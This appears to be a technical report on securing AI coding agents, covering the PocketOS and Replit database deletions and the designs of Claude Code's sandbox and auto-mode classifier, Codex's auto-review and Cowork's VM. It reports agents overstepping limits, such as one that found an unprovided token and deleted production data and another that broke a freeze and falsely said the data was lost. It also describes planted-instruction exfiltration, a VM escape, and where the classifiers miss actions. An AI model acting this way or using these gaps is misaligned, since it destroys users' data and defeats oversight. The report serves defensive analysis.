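The volume held production data. Its backups were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

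More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The safety rule the agent quoted also doesn't quite fit, because it forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a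 git command.

### Where the accounts disagree

Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the sequence of events but disputes two of Crane's complaints.

Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had administrator access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

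Both men are partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limited where a token worked, but the only item on Abdelwahab's list that limited what it could do there was the set of permissions that users grant to outside apps. Even at the narrowest setting, a token for managing domains in production could probably still have deleted the production database.

The second dispute is about backups. Crane wrote that they were gone, but Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the agent's request only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. That account is hard to reconcile with Railway's documentation. In November 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. When Railway launched the feature, its *Volume Backups* gave the answer "It doesn't" to a question about how the feature would help someone who deleted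 the volume.

An exchange eleven days before the PocketOS deletion makes Railway's position look worse. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), a Railway customer, describes deleting the wrong volume through the same API while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The customer does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway evidently had copies that it could use to restore PocketOS's data, but customers had no reason to count on them.

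Accounts of the recovery also differ. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), dated 4 May, describes PocketOS running on a three-month-old backup with significant gaps. That matches Crane's first post, and IANS Research probably missed the later news.

### One decision and four design faults

The agent decided to delete storage that nobody had mentioned, using a token that nobody had given it. In the first section's terms, this was overeagerness combined with an honest error about which data the volume held. Four features of the surrounding system turned this one bad decision into a disaster.

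The token's scope was far too wide for a job that involved only web domains, which is a plain failure of least privilege.

Work in staging could also reach production. Railway separates the two environments, but a token for the whole account worked in both, and PocketOS had left it where an agent working on staging could read it. Some critics said Crane had given the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports his reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." With ambient authority, leaving a token where an agent can find it has the same effect as giving the agent access.

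The deletion needed no second check. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours and emailed a link to undo the deletion. The API deleted volumes immediately because automated scripts had long relied on that behavior. Complete mediation rules out this sort of gap, where a safeguard covers only one route to the same action.

Finally, the credential that could delete the data could also delete its backups, which Crane called a copy "in the same blast radius as the original".

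Railway repaired the third fault within days. It now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too, along with the deletion of the backups. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's scope. Railway steers agents towards its MCP server, where a user logs in through a browser, picks the projects an agent may manage, and leaves no token on disk. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and called the API directly. Another agent in the same position could do the same and ignore the MCP server, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

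### Each control on its own

How much would PocketOS have lost if it had had only one of the missing controls?

If the token had only allowed changes to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request and the database would have survived. The agent could still have removed PocketOS's domains and taken the service offline for a while. It might also have kept searching and found a key with broader permissions.

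If PocketOS had kept staging in a separate account, and the agent had been able to read only that account's credentials, the agent would have deleted a staging volume and its backups. PocketOS would have lost some test data and perhaps an afternoon of work.

A 48-hour delay would not have stopped the agent, but Crane could have undone the deletion himself, with only a short outage, because he noticed it quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, and a deletion made on a Friday afternoon becomes permanent on Sunday. It also protects only against the operations it covers. A command that empties the tables inside a database leaves the volume in place, so it doesn't trigger the delay.

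An independent backup would not have prevented the deletion or the outage, but it would have limited the data loss. If PocketOS had copied its database every night to another provider, under a key the agent could not reach, it would have lost at most a day's bookings and the hours needed to restore the copy. PocketOS did have an offsite backup, but it was too old. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now advises customers to practise restoring a backup and to record how long it takes and how old the copy is. Storage is cheap, at 1.5 cents per gigabyte per month. However, the guide's worked example puts the copies in the same Railway project as the database, where a token like the one in this case could probably delete them too, so the guide's alternative of storing them outside Railway is safer.

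Narrow tokens and separate environments would thus have protected the production data completely, while the delay and the backup would have let PocketOS recover most or all of it. Only a delay or a backup, however, would have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, because that person had a good reason to be working on production with permission to delete things. A company therefore needs at least one control of each kind.

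Delays and backups do not protect against theft. On 21 October 2026, Railway disclosed that an outsider might have read secrets its customers had stored there, including database passwords. A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, but many products still do not offer one. For example, in *Railway's security incident*, a post for the database company Prisma, Datta (2026) tells customers that Prisma's database passwords always grant full read and write access.

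### Replit had one database for two purposes

In the best-known earlier case, the vendor adopted environment separation only after the damage. Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that this happened during a declared freeze on all changes.

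The account by Replit's customer SaaStr, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, explains that the test version and the live app shared a single database, which the team had not realised. Replit's agent had access to production from the start, whereas the PocketOS agent had to search for a key. SaaStr had repeated its instructions eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr got its records back.

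Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", in a post quoted by SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025). Within days Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases.

According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now cannot modify the production database. It can inspect live data only through a read-only copy. If someone removes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days. If these protections had been in place in July 2025, the agent would have destroyed only test data.

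Some connections between the two sides remain, because an app needs a way to change its live database. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the tables to production. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the safety of the live data depends on the user reading the warning. The protection applies to databases that Replit manages. If an app instead uses an outside database through a password stored in its settings, the agent can probably still change that database. Older apps took longer to fix. Until June 2026, some copies of an app still shared one database with the original, including the published versions.

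### Was it the model or the platform?

There is a serious case against the model, which guessed despite instructions not to. When it met an obstacle in a test system, it searched for a token and used it to delete the production database instead of stopping to ask. The token had done no harm until an agent used it. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one that the agent carried on after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop the deletion. Some vendors now try to block overeager actions automatically, as the next section describes.

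Switching to a better model, the usual advice after a model error, may not prevent another deletion. Crane had already paid for Anthropic's flagship at the time. Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that its successor, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. One case does not show how often this happens, and newer models may well make the mistake less often, but the case does show that a company cannot safely leave its only copy of anything to a model's judgement.

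The evidence against the platform is stronger, because the same request caused the same kind of loss in a case where no agent was mentioned. Railway's staff explained on 13 April exactly how the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard, but the company closed the gap only after the PocketOS story had spread. When Crane first reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals for this. Evals, which test how a system behaves, can estimate how often an agent will try to delete the wrong thing, but they don't block the request.

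PocketOS deserves some of the blame too. It kept a powerful token in an ordinary file and let its offsite backup get three months old, although Railway's documentation warned about the other backups. Crane rejects this in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, asking whether someone who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist is to blame for the failure because they had the accident. The comparison works for the token, since Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, but it works less well for the backups.

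Railway, the platform, was mostly responsible for the size of the loss. A better model would have made the deletion less likely, but Railway could have made it reversible no matter who sent the request, and it added that protection within a week.

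## Claude Code: permission prompts, sandbox and automatic approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer, where it edits files, runs shell commands and uses the network with much the same authority as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Anthropic first relied on the user to approve each risky action. In October 2025 it added a sandbox in which commands could run without approval, and in 2026 it had a second model make most of the remaining decisions. Anthropic made both changes in response to approval fatigue, which also led OpenClaw's users to turn their prompts off.

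### Asking the user each time

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. They accepted about 93% of the permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

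Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly everything, and the 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

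The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are in real use. The artificial setting could explain a low refusal rate, but not why the rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

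Experienced users used automatic approval more than beginners did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They watched for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. That can work for a long refactoring job, but it would not have worked at PocketOS, because a single request did the damage.

### The sandbox of October 2025

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025) introduced a sandbox that limits what shell commands can reach, so that they can run without a permission prompt. Commands can write only to the folder the user is working in, and they have no direct connection to the network. Their traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which permits only approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

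The operating system enforces both boundaries, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so they apply to every program a command starts, including a script the model just wrote. A permission prompt shows the user only the command, so it can't provide complete mediation.

The sandbox's filesystem and network restrictions depend on each other. If a command had open network access, it could read a private key and send it to a stranger. If it could write anywhere, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network.

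In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience and doesn't count mistakes or attacks that the sandbox stopped.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it runs on Windows only inside a Linux subsystem. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs the commands without it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A setting can change this behavior.

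When the sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) run outside it. Some developer tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, and a user who exempts one gives it full access to the computer.

Claude Code may retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Usually the user or the second model must approve the retry, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid permission prompts may not realise that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns these retries off.

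By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. The launch announcement suggested otherwise, describing limits on which directories the agent could "access or modify". Unless the user lists the files to hide, only the network boundary can stop a command from sending out a private key. That boundary is imperfect because the proxy checks the name of the requested site but normally doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for leaking data.

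Claude Code has a better option for credentials, called masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy substitutes the key only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. However, masking requires some setup, and on a Mac it simply blocks access to credential files.

The cloud version of Claude Code, which Anthropic launched on the same day as the sandbox, applies a similar idea to GitHub. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing to the right branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

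Sandboxed commands cannot change Claude Code's settings, its hooks or the files that run when a terminal opens, and users cannot exempt individual files from this rule. Amp and OpenClaw both had problems because an agent could edit its own settings.

### Auto mode

A sandbox helps less when a task needs the network or the user's accounts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a production database. All three agents were overeager, in the sense used earlier in this report, and had authority that their tasks required.

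Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. It began as a research preview for Team customers, as described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

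Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test and publish the result. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

- **Reading and searching files.** These actions can't change anything, so they go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python command".
- **Editing files in the project.** These edits also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
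- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If it flags an action, it processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. This saves money because the slower second stage runs only on flagged actions and can reuse most of the processing from the first.

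Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain planted instructions. If instructions on a web page cause the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown site, the classifier receives the request to send passwords to a site the user never mentioned, without the text of the page.

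Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback, which is that if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

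Anthropic now also gives the classifier the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that might discard unsaved work, the state of the code repository. A stranger may have written those instructions if the project was copied from the internet, so the classifier is no longer completely isolated from outside text.

A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. It adds a warning when it finds something suspicious and leaves the result in place.

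The classifier checks an action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The default list had more than twenty block rules at launch and more than forty by November, covering actions such as production releases, printing live passwords and deleting resources the agent didn't create. The separate check on authorisation makes any gaps in the list less dangerous.

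The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Replit had no such check when SaaStr declared its freeze. But such a limit exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message that states it when it condenses a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. If no user was present, the original version ended the run. The version documented in November refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, which weakens the protection against an agent that keeps trying.

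Auto mode would probably have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's volume. Anthropic says that auto mode should block an agent that searches for spare tokens after a login error. However, the built-in file search skips the classifier, so the agent could probably still have found the Railway token if it was somewhere in the project. The classifier was most likely to block the request to delete the volume, which the user had never mentioned, but it misses some requests that it should block.

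### What the tests found

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions and published the results itself. For the set of real calls, the error rate is the share of harmless calls that auto mode blocked. For the other two sets, it is the share of dangerous actions that auto mode let through.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
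| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage reduces false blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. This is probably the right tradeoff for a tool that people leave running for hours, since users who get constant false alarms will go back to switching the checks off.

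The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is larger and gives a more precise figure, but only for the kinds of data theft its designers thought of.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. It sometimes also treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped enough to justify the other errors it caused.

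The agent can also retry after a block. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), before the limit of three consecutive blocks took effect. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will usually return the same result for the same command, but a persistent agent varies its approach.

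Auto mode is clearly safer than running Claude Code with all prompts switched off. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably less safe for users who actually read every command, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people belong to the careful group. Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Reasonable doubts about the experiment's setting don't reverse such a large gap. But the commands were "clearly dangerous", and auto mode's known weakness is judging whether the user agreed to something. A real user knows what she meant by "clean up", so the experiment probably overstates the classifier's performance on the cases it finds hardest.

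Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a two-week trial. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

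*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against using a second language model as the foundation of security, and auto mode uses one, a classifier, as its main check. Anthropic's position is similar to the paper's. It describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and advises people to add a container or virtual machine when the agent runs unattended. But the sandbox is optional, so a user who accepts every default has the classifier and no sandbox.

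### Two assumptions that failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it and started Claude Code, which read the project's settings file before it displayed the prompt to trust the folder. A hostile author could define a hook in that file, and its command would run before the prompt appeared.

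The designers had assumed that files on the user's own disk were safe to process, even when a stranger had written them. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to answer a prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project. Claude Code now also ignores a project's settings file if it tries to turn on auto mode or switch off permission prompts. After the user accepts, a project's settings can still exempt commands from the sandbox unless an administrator has locked it. Much of the protection therefore depends on that one prompt, which users may accept without reading, like any other.

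The other failure came from an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher posing as a colleague emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like ordinary setup work, but it included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Claude's defences assume that a request typed by the user reflects what the user wants. Here the employee supplied the harmful request without understanding it, so it did not look out of place. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Both the employee and the agent were confused deputies, as the first section uses the term.

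Anthropic's remedy is to rely on limits that apply regardless of intent. Network rules can block the upload no matter who asked for it, and file rules can keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code supports both, but the user has to turn on the sandbox and list the credential files. Auto mode has since gained some rules that a user's request can't override. One blocks sending secrets or private code outside, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This rule would probably have helped the employee, although it still depends on the classifier recognising such an upload.

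After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on their internal chat system, then realised that some of the company's agents read the chat. They added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### How OpenAI's Codex divides the work

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started with a sandbox and added automatic review of requests to go beyond it. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission. In a version-controlled project, Codex by default can edit files and run commands in the project folder, has no network access, and asks for approval to go beyond these limits. In other folders, it recommends read-only access.

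| | Claude Code, October and November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network access in the sandbox | Approved domains, through a proxy | None |
| Default reviewer | Classifier | The user |
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
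| If an automatic reviewer fails | The action does not run | The action does not run |

Codex's defaults rely less on anyone's judgement, because the operating system confines a command before a person or model considers it. However, if a user turns on network access for commands, those commands can reach any site unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that restricts them. Codex also makes its own settings folder and the project's version-control data read-only, which guards against an agent rewriting its own permissions.

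Codex's cloud version handles credentials especially well. Secrets are available while the system installs the software a project needs, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them. This doesn't suit tasks in which the agent itself must log in to something.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI found that users there tired of permission prompts too, and a sizeable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Their paper, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), describes an optional reviewer, a separate agent that takes over the user's approvals. The sandbox stays in place, and the reviewer considers only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

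In the paper's illustration of internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer alternative for 4 of the rejected actions and stops to ask the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, compared with 83% for Claude Code's auto mode. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it doesn't protect against harm an agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's own staff work under tighter rules than its customers do by default. The company says it requires the sandbox, turns on automatic review, and restricts which sites Codex can contact.

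In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of the two reviewers from Trajectory Labs. The testers planted instructions in material that the agents would read, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the design didn't obviously favour Anthropic.

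But the result is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with all the checks switched off. That left the classifier almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, so OpenAI's reviewer stopped a far larger share of the attacks in this test. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

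## claude.ai and Claude Cowork: containers, virtual machines and network limits

Anthropic wrote Claude Code's permission prompts for developers, who can read shell commands, but most users of claude.ai and Claude Cowork can't. claude.ai is a chat service that also writes and runs code on Anthropic's servers. Cowork, released as a research preview in January 2026, does office work such as sorting files and drafting reports, and at first it ran on the user's own computer. A bookkeeper has no good way to judge a shell command that deletes temporary files, so Anthropic concluded that such users need a boundary that is always on and allows no exceptions. Cowork's boundary was working as intended during what Anthropic calls its most consequential incident.

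### Three kinds of boundary

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use a file or a network connection. Types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the confined program can reach.

In a process sandbox, such as Claude Code's, the program runs directly on the host's kernel, which blocks requests that break a list of rules. An ordinary container, such as OpenClaw's Docker option, also uses the host's kernel. gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel handles most of the container's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor is still inside a tightly restricted process and needs another flaw to escape it.

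A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete operating system, called the guest, while a program called the hypervisor gives it a share of the host's hardware. To reach the host, someone with full control of the guest still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or misuse something the host shares, such as a folder.

| | Process sandbox | gVisor container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | The kernel, and whatever files the rules allow | A narrow part of the kernel | Hardware, and any shared folders |
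| Start-up cost | Almost none | Starting a container | Booting an operating system |
| What an escape exposes | The user's files and accounts | The server, and perhaps other customers' work | The host computer |
| Anthropic's use | Claude Code | claude.ai | Cowork on the desktop |

Anthropic compares the start-up overhead without giving figures. On a laptop, the resources a VM uses while running also matter. *Inside Claude Cowork*, a teardown of the Mac version by the security firm Pluto Security, describes a VM with four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image.

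### claude.ai throws its container away

When someone asks claude.ai for a chart, Claude writes a program and runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container lasts for one session. A planted instruction could spoil the chart or leak a file the user had uploaded, but it couldn't reach the user's computer.

Anthropic was therefore mostly protecting its own servers, and its customers from one another. Before launch, its engineers worked mostly on network settings, logins between internal services and the software that manages the containers. Attackers had been testing gVisor for years, whereas Anthropic's additions were new. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work on files where the user keeps them.

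### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork was meant to work on those files. If a user wants it to sort a folder of receipts, she selects the folder and Cowork mounts it, making it appear inside the VM as if it were stored there. Anthropic says this folder and Cowork's own settings folder are the only parts of the computer visible from inside the VM.

A mounted folder can be read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option is useful against accidental mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands "tidy up" can't delete last year's receipts, though it can presumably still overwrite them. Anthropic also warns other developers about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside an approved folder may lead outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed.

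The user's credentials stay in the keychain, the host's password store. The VM receives a narrower-scoped token for one session. If the session goes wrong, revoking the token ends the agent's access without affecting the user's login.

Pluto Security found that Cowork's main service inside the VM ran with full administrator rights and that the guest had no firewall rules. However, Anthropic had put the main security boundary around the VM. Two of the six isolation mechanisms it counts sit outside the guest's kernel and would keep working if the agent took over the guest.

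In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that the boundary was weaker than described, because a local Cowork session could reach the Mac's whole disk. Cowork shared the disk with the VM and relied on restrictions inside the guest to hide it. That protection failed once something in the guest gained administrator rights. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the exposed files included login keys for servers and cloud accounts, and that Accomplish AI estimated about 500,000 users were affected. Cowork's keychain arrangement didn't protect keys kept in ordinary files. Under least privilege, Cowork would have shared only the chosen folders with the VM. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes Anthropic's response as partial, since people who kept running Cowork locally had to tighten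 their own settings.

Some of Cowork's abilities operate outside the VM, as Anthropic openly states. An optional extension lets the agent control the user's own Chrome browser, including every site where the user is logged in, and computer use lets it operate the mouse and keyboard on the user's actual desktop. If a user turns these on to file expenses on a company website, the VM does not limit what the agent does there.

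### Moving the agent loop out

In the first version, the agent loop (the harness's cycle of model calls and actions) also ran inside the VM. No program outside the VM could grant an exception, whereas Claude Code can let a command run outside its sandbox.

When the VM didn't start, Cowork didn't work at all and Claude couldn't help the user find out why, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the VM and onto the host, leaving code execution in the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, from June 2026, Cowork can now keep reading files and fetching web pages while the VM is down. Only shell commands and code fail, with the message "workspace unavailable".

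Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, where they were hard to audit and tended to break when a new Cowork release updated the VM. Some had to run on the host anyway because they needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security because the VM still confines the code Claude runs. But the agent's built-in tools for reading and writing files also moved out of the VM. Cowork's own permission system now keeps those tools inside the approved folders, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. A mistake in that system could expose any file the user can open, because the VM no longer provides a second barrier. Local MCP servers also run with the user's permissions, like any other program the user installs. Administrators can turn these servers off, but individual users have to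 judge for themselves whether to trust one, which the people Anthropic designed Cowork for often can't do.

I think most people would still accept the tradeoff, because users who can't start a program soon uninstall it or switch to one with weaker protections.

### Moving the VM to the cloud

Users also disliked the VM's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop, according to Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, quoted in Willison (2026), *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Cowork became available on the web and on phones on 7 July 2026, and that its tasks began to run in the cloud by default. Since 6 October, new tasks on the individual Pro and Max plans run only in the cloud. Companies on Team and Enterprise plans can still choose where tasks run for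 now, according to Clubic's *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud version, which resembles claude.ai. Each session gets a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours. Tokens for connected services, such as a mailbox, never enter the sandbox because Anthropic's servers call those services. When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it sends a request to the desktop app, which checks the request and serves files only from folders the user has connected.

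An agent that escaped this sandbox would no longer end up on the user's laptop. But Clubic explains that Cowork sends a copy of any file the task opens to Anthropic's servers, where it stays until the user deletes the session. A law firm may well prefer the risks of the local VM to having its files copied there.

### An approved destination is a grant of capability

Both versions limit where the agent can send data. The local VM had an allowlist of approved internet domains and a proxy that refused connections to any other. This form of egress control follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The list had to include Anthropic's API, since Cowork can't work without calling Claude.

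Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that this one entry was enough to let an attacker steal a user's documents. The security firm hid instructions in a file that a user might download and give to Cowork. Claude followed them and uploaded a confidential loan document to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list, and the user saw no approval request. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and then got a similar result with Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better.

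Nothing had escaped from the VM, but its designers had wrongly assumed that data sent to an approved address would stay with parties the user trusts. Anyone can open an Anthropic account, so data sent to an Anthropic address can end up in a stranger's storage.

Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind most of the attacks in the first section's table, had already reported the same weakness in claude.ai's container to Anthropic in 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed his report, then acknowledged on 30 October that it should not have. PromptArmor says the flaw was still there when Cowork inherited the container's rules in January. Anthropic was then advising Cowork's users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". That advice is hard to reconcile with its own view that these users can't judge what an agent is doing.

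Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. Approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. If a company approves a code-hosting site so its agent can download a library, the agent can also publish text on that site, unless something else prevents it. An administrator who reads the list as "places we trust" will miss what a stranger with an account on the site could receive there.

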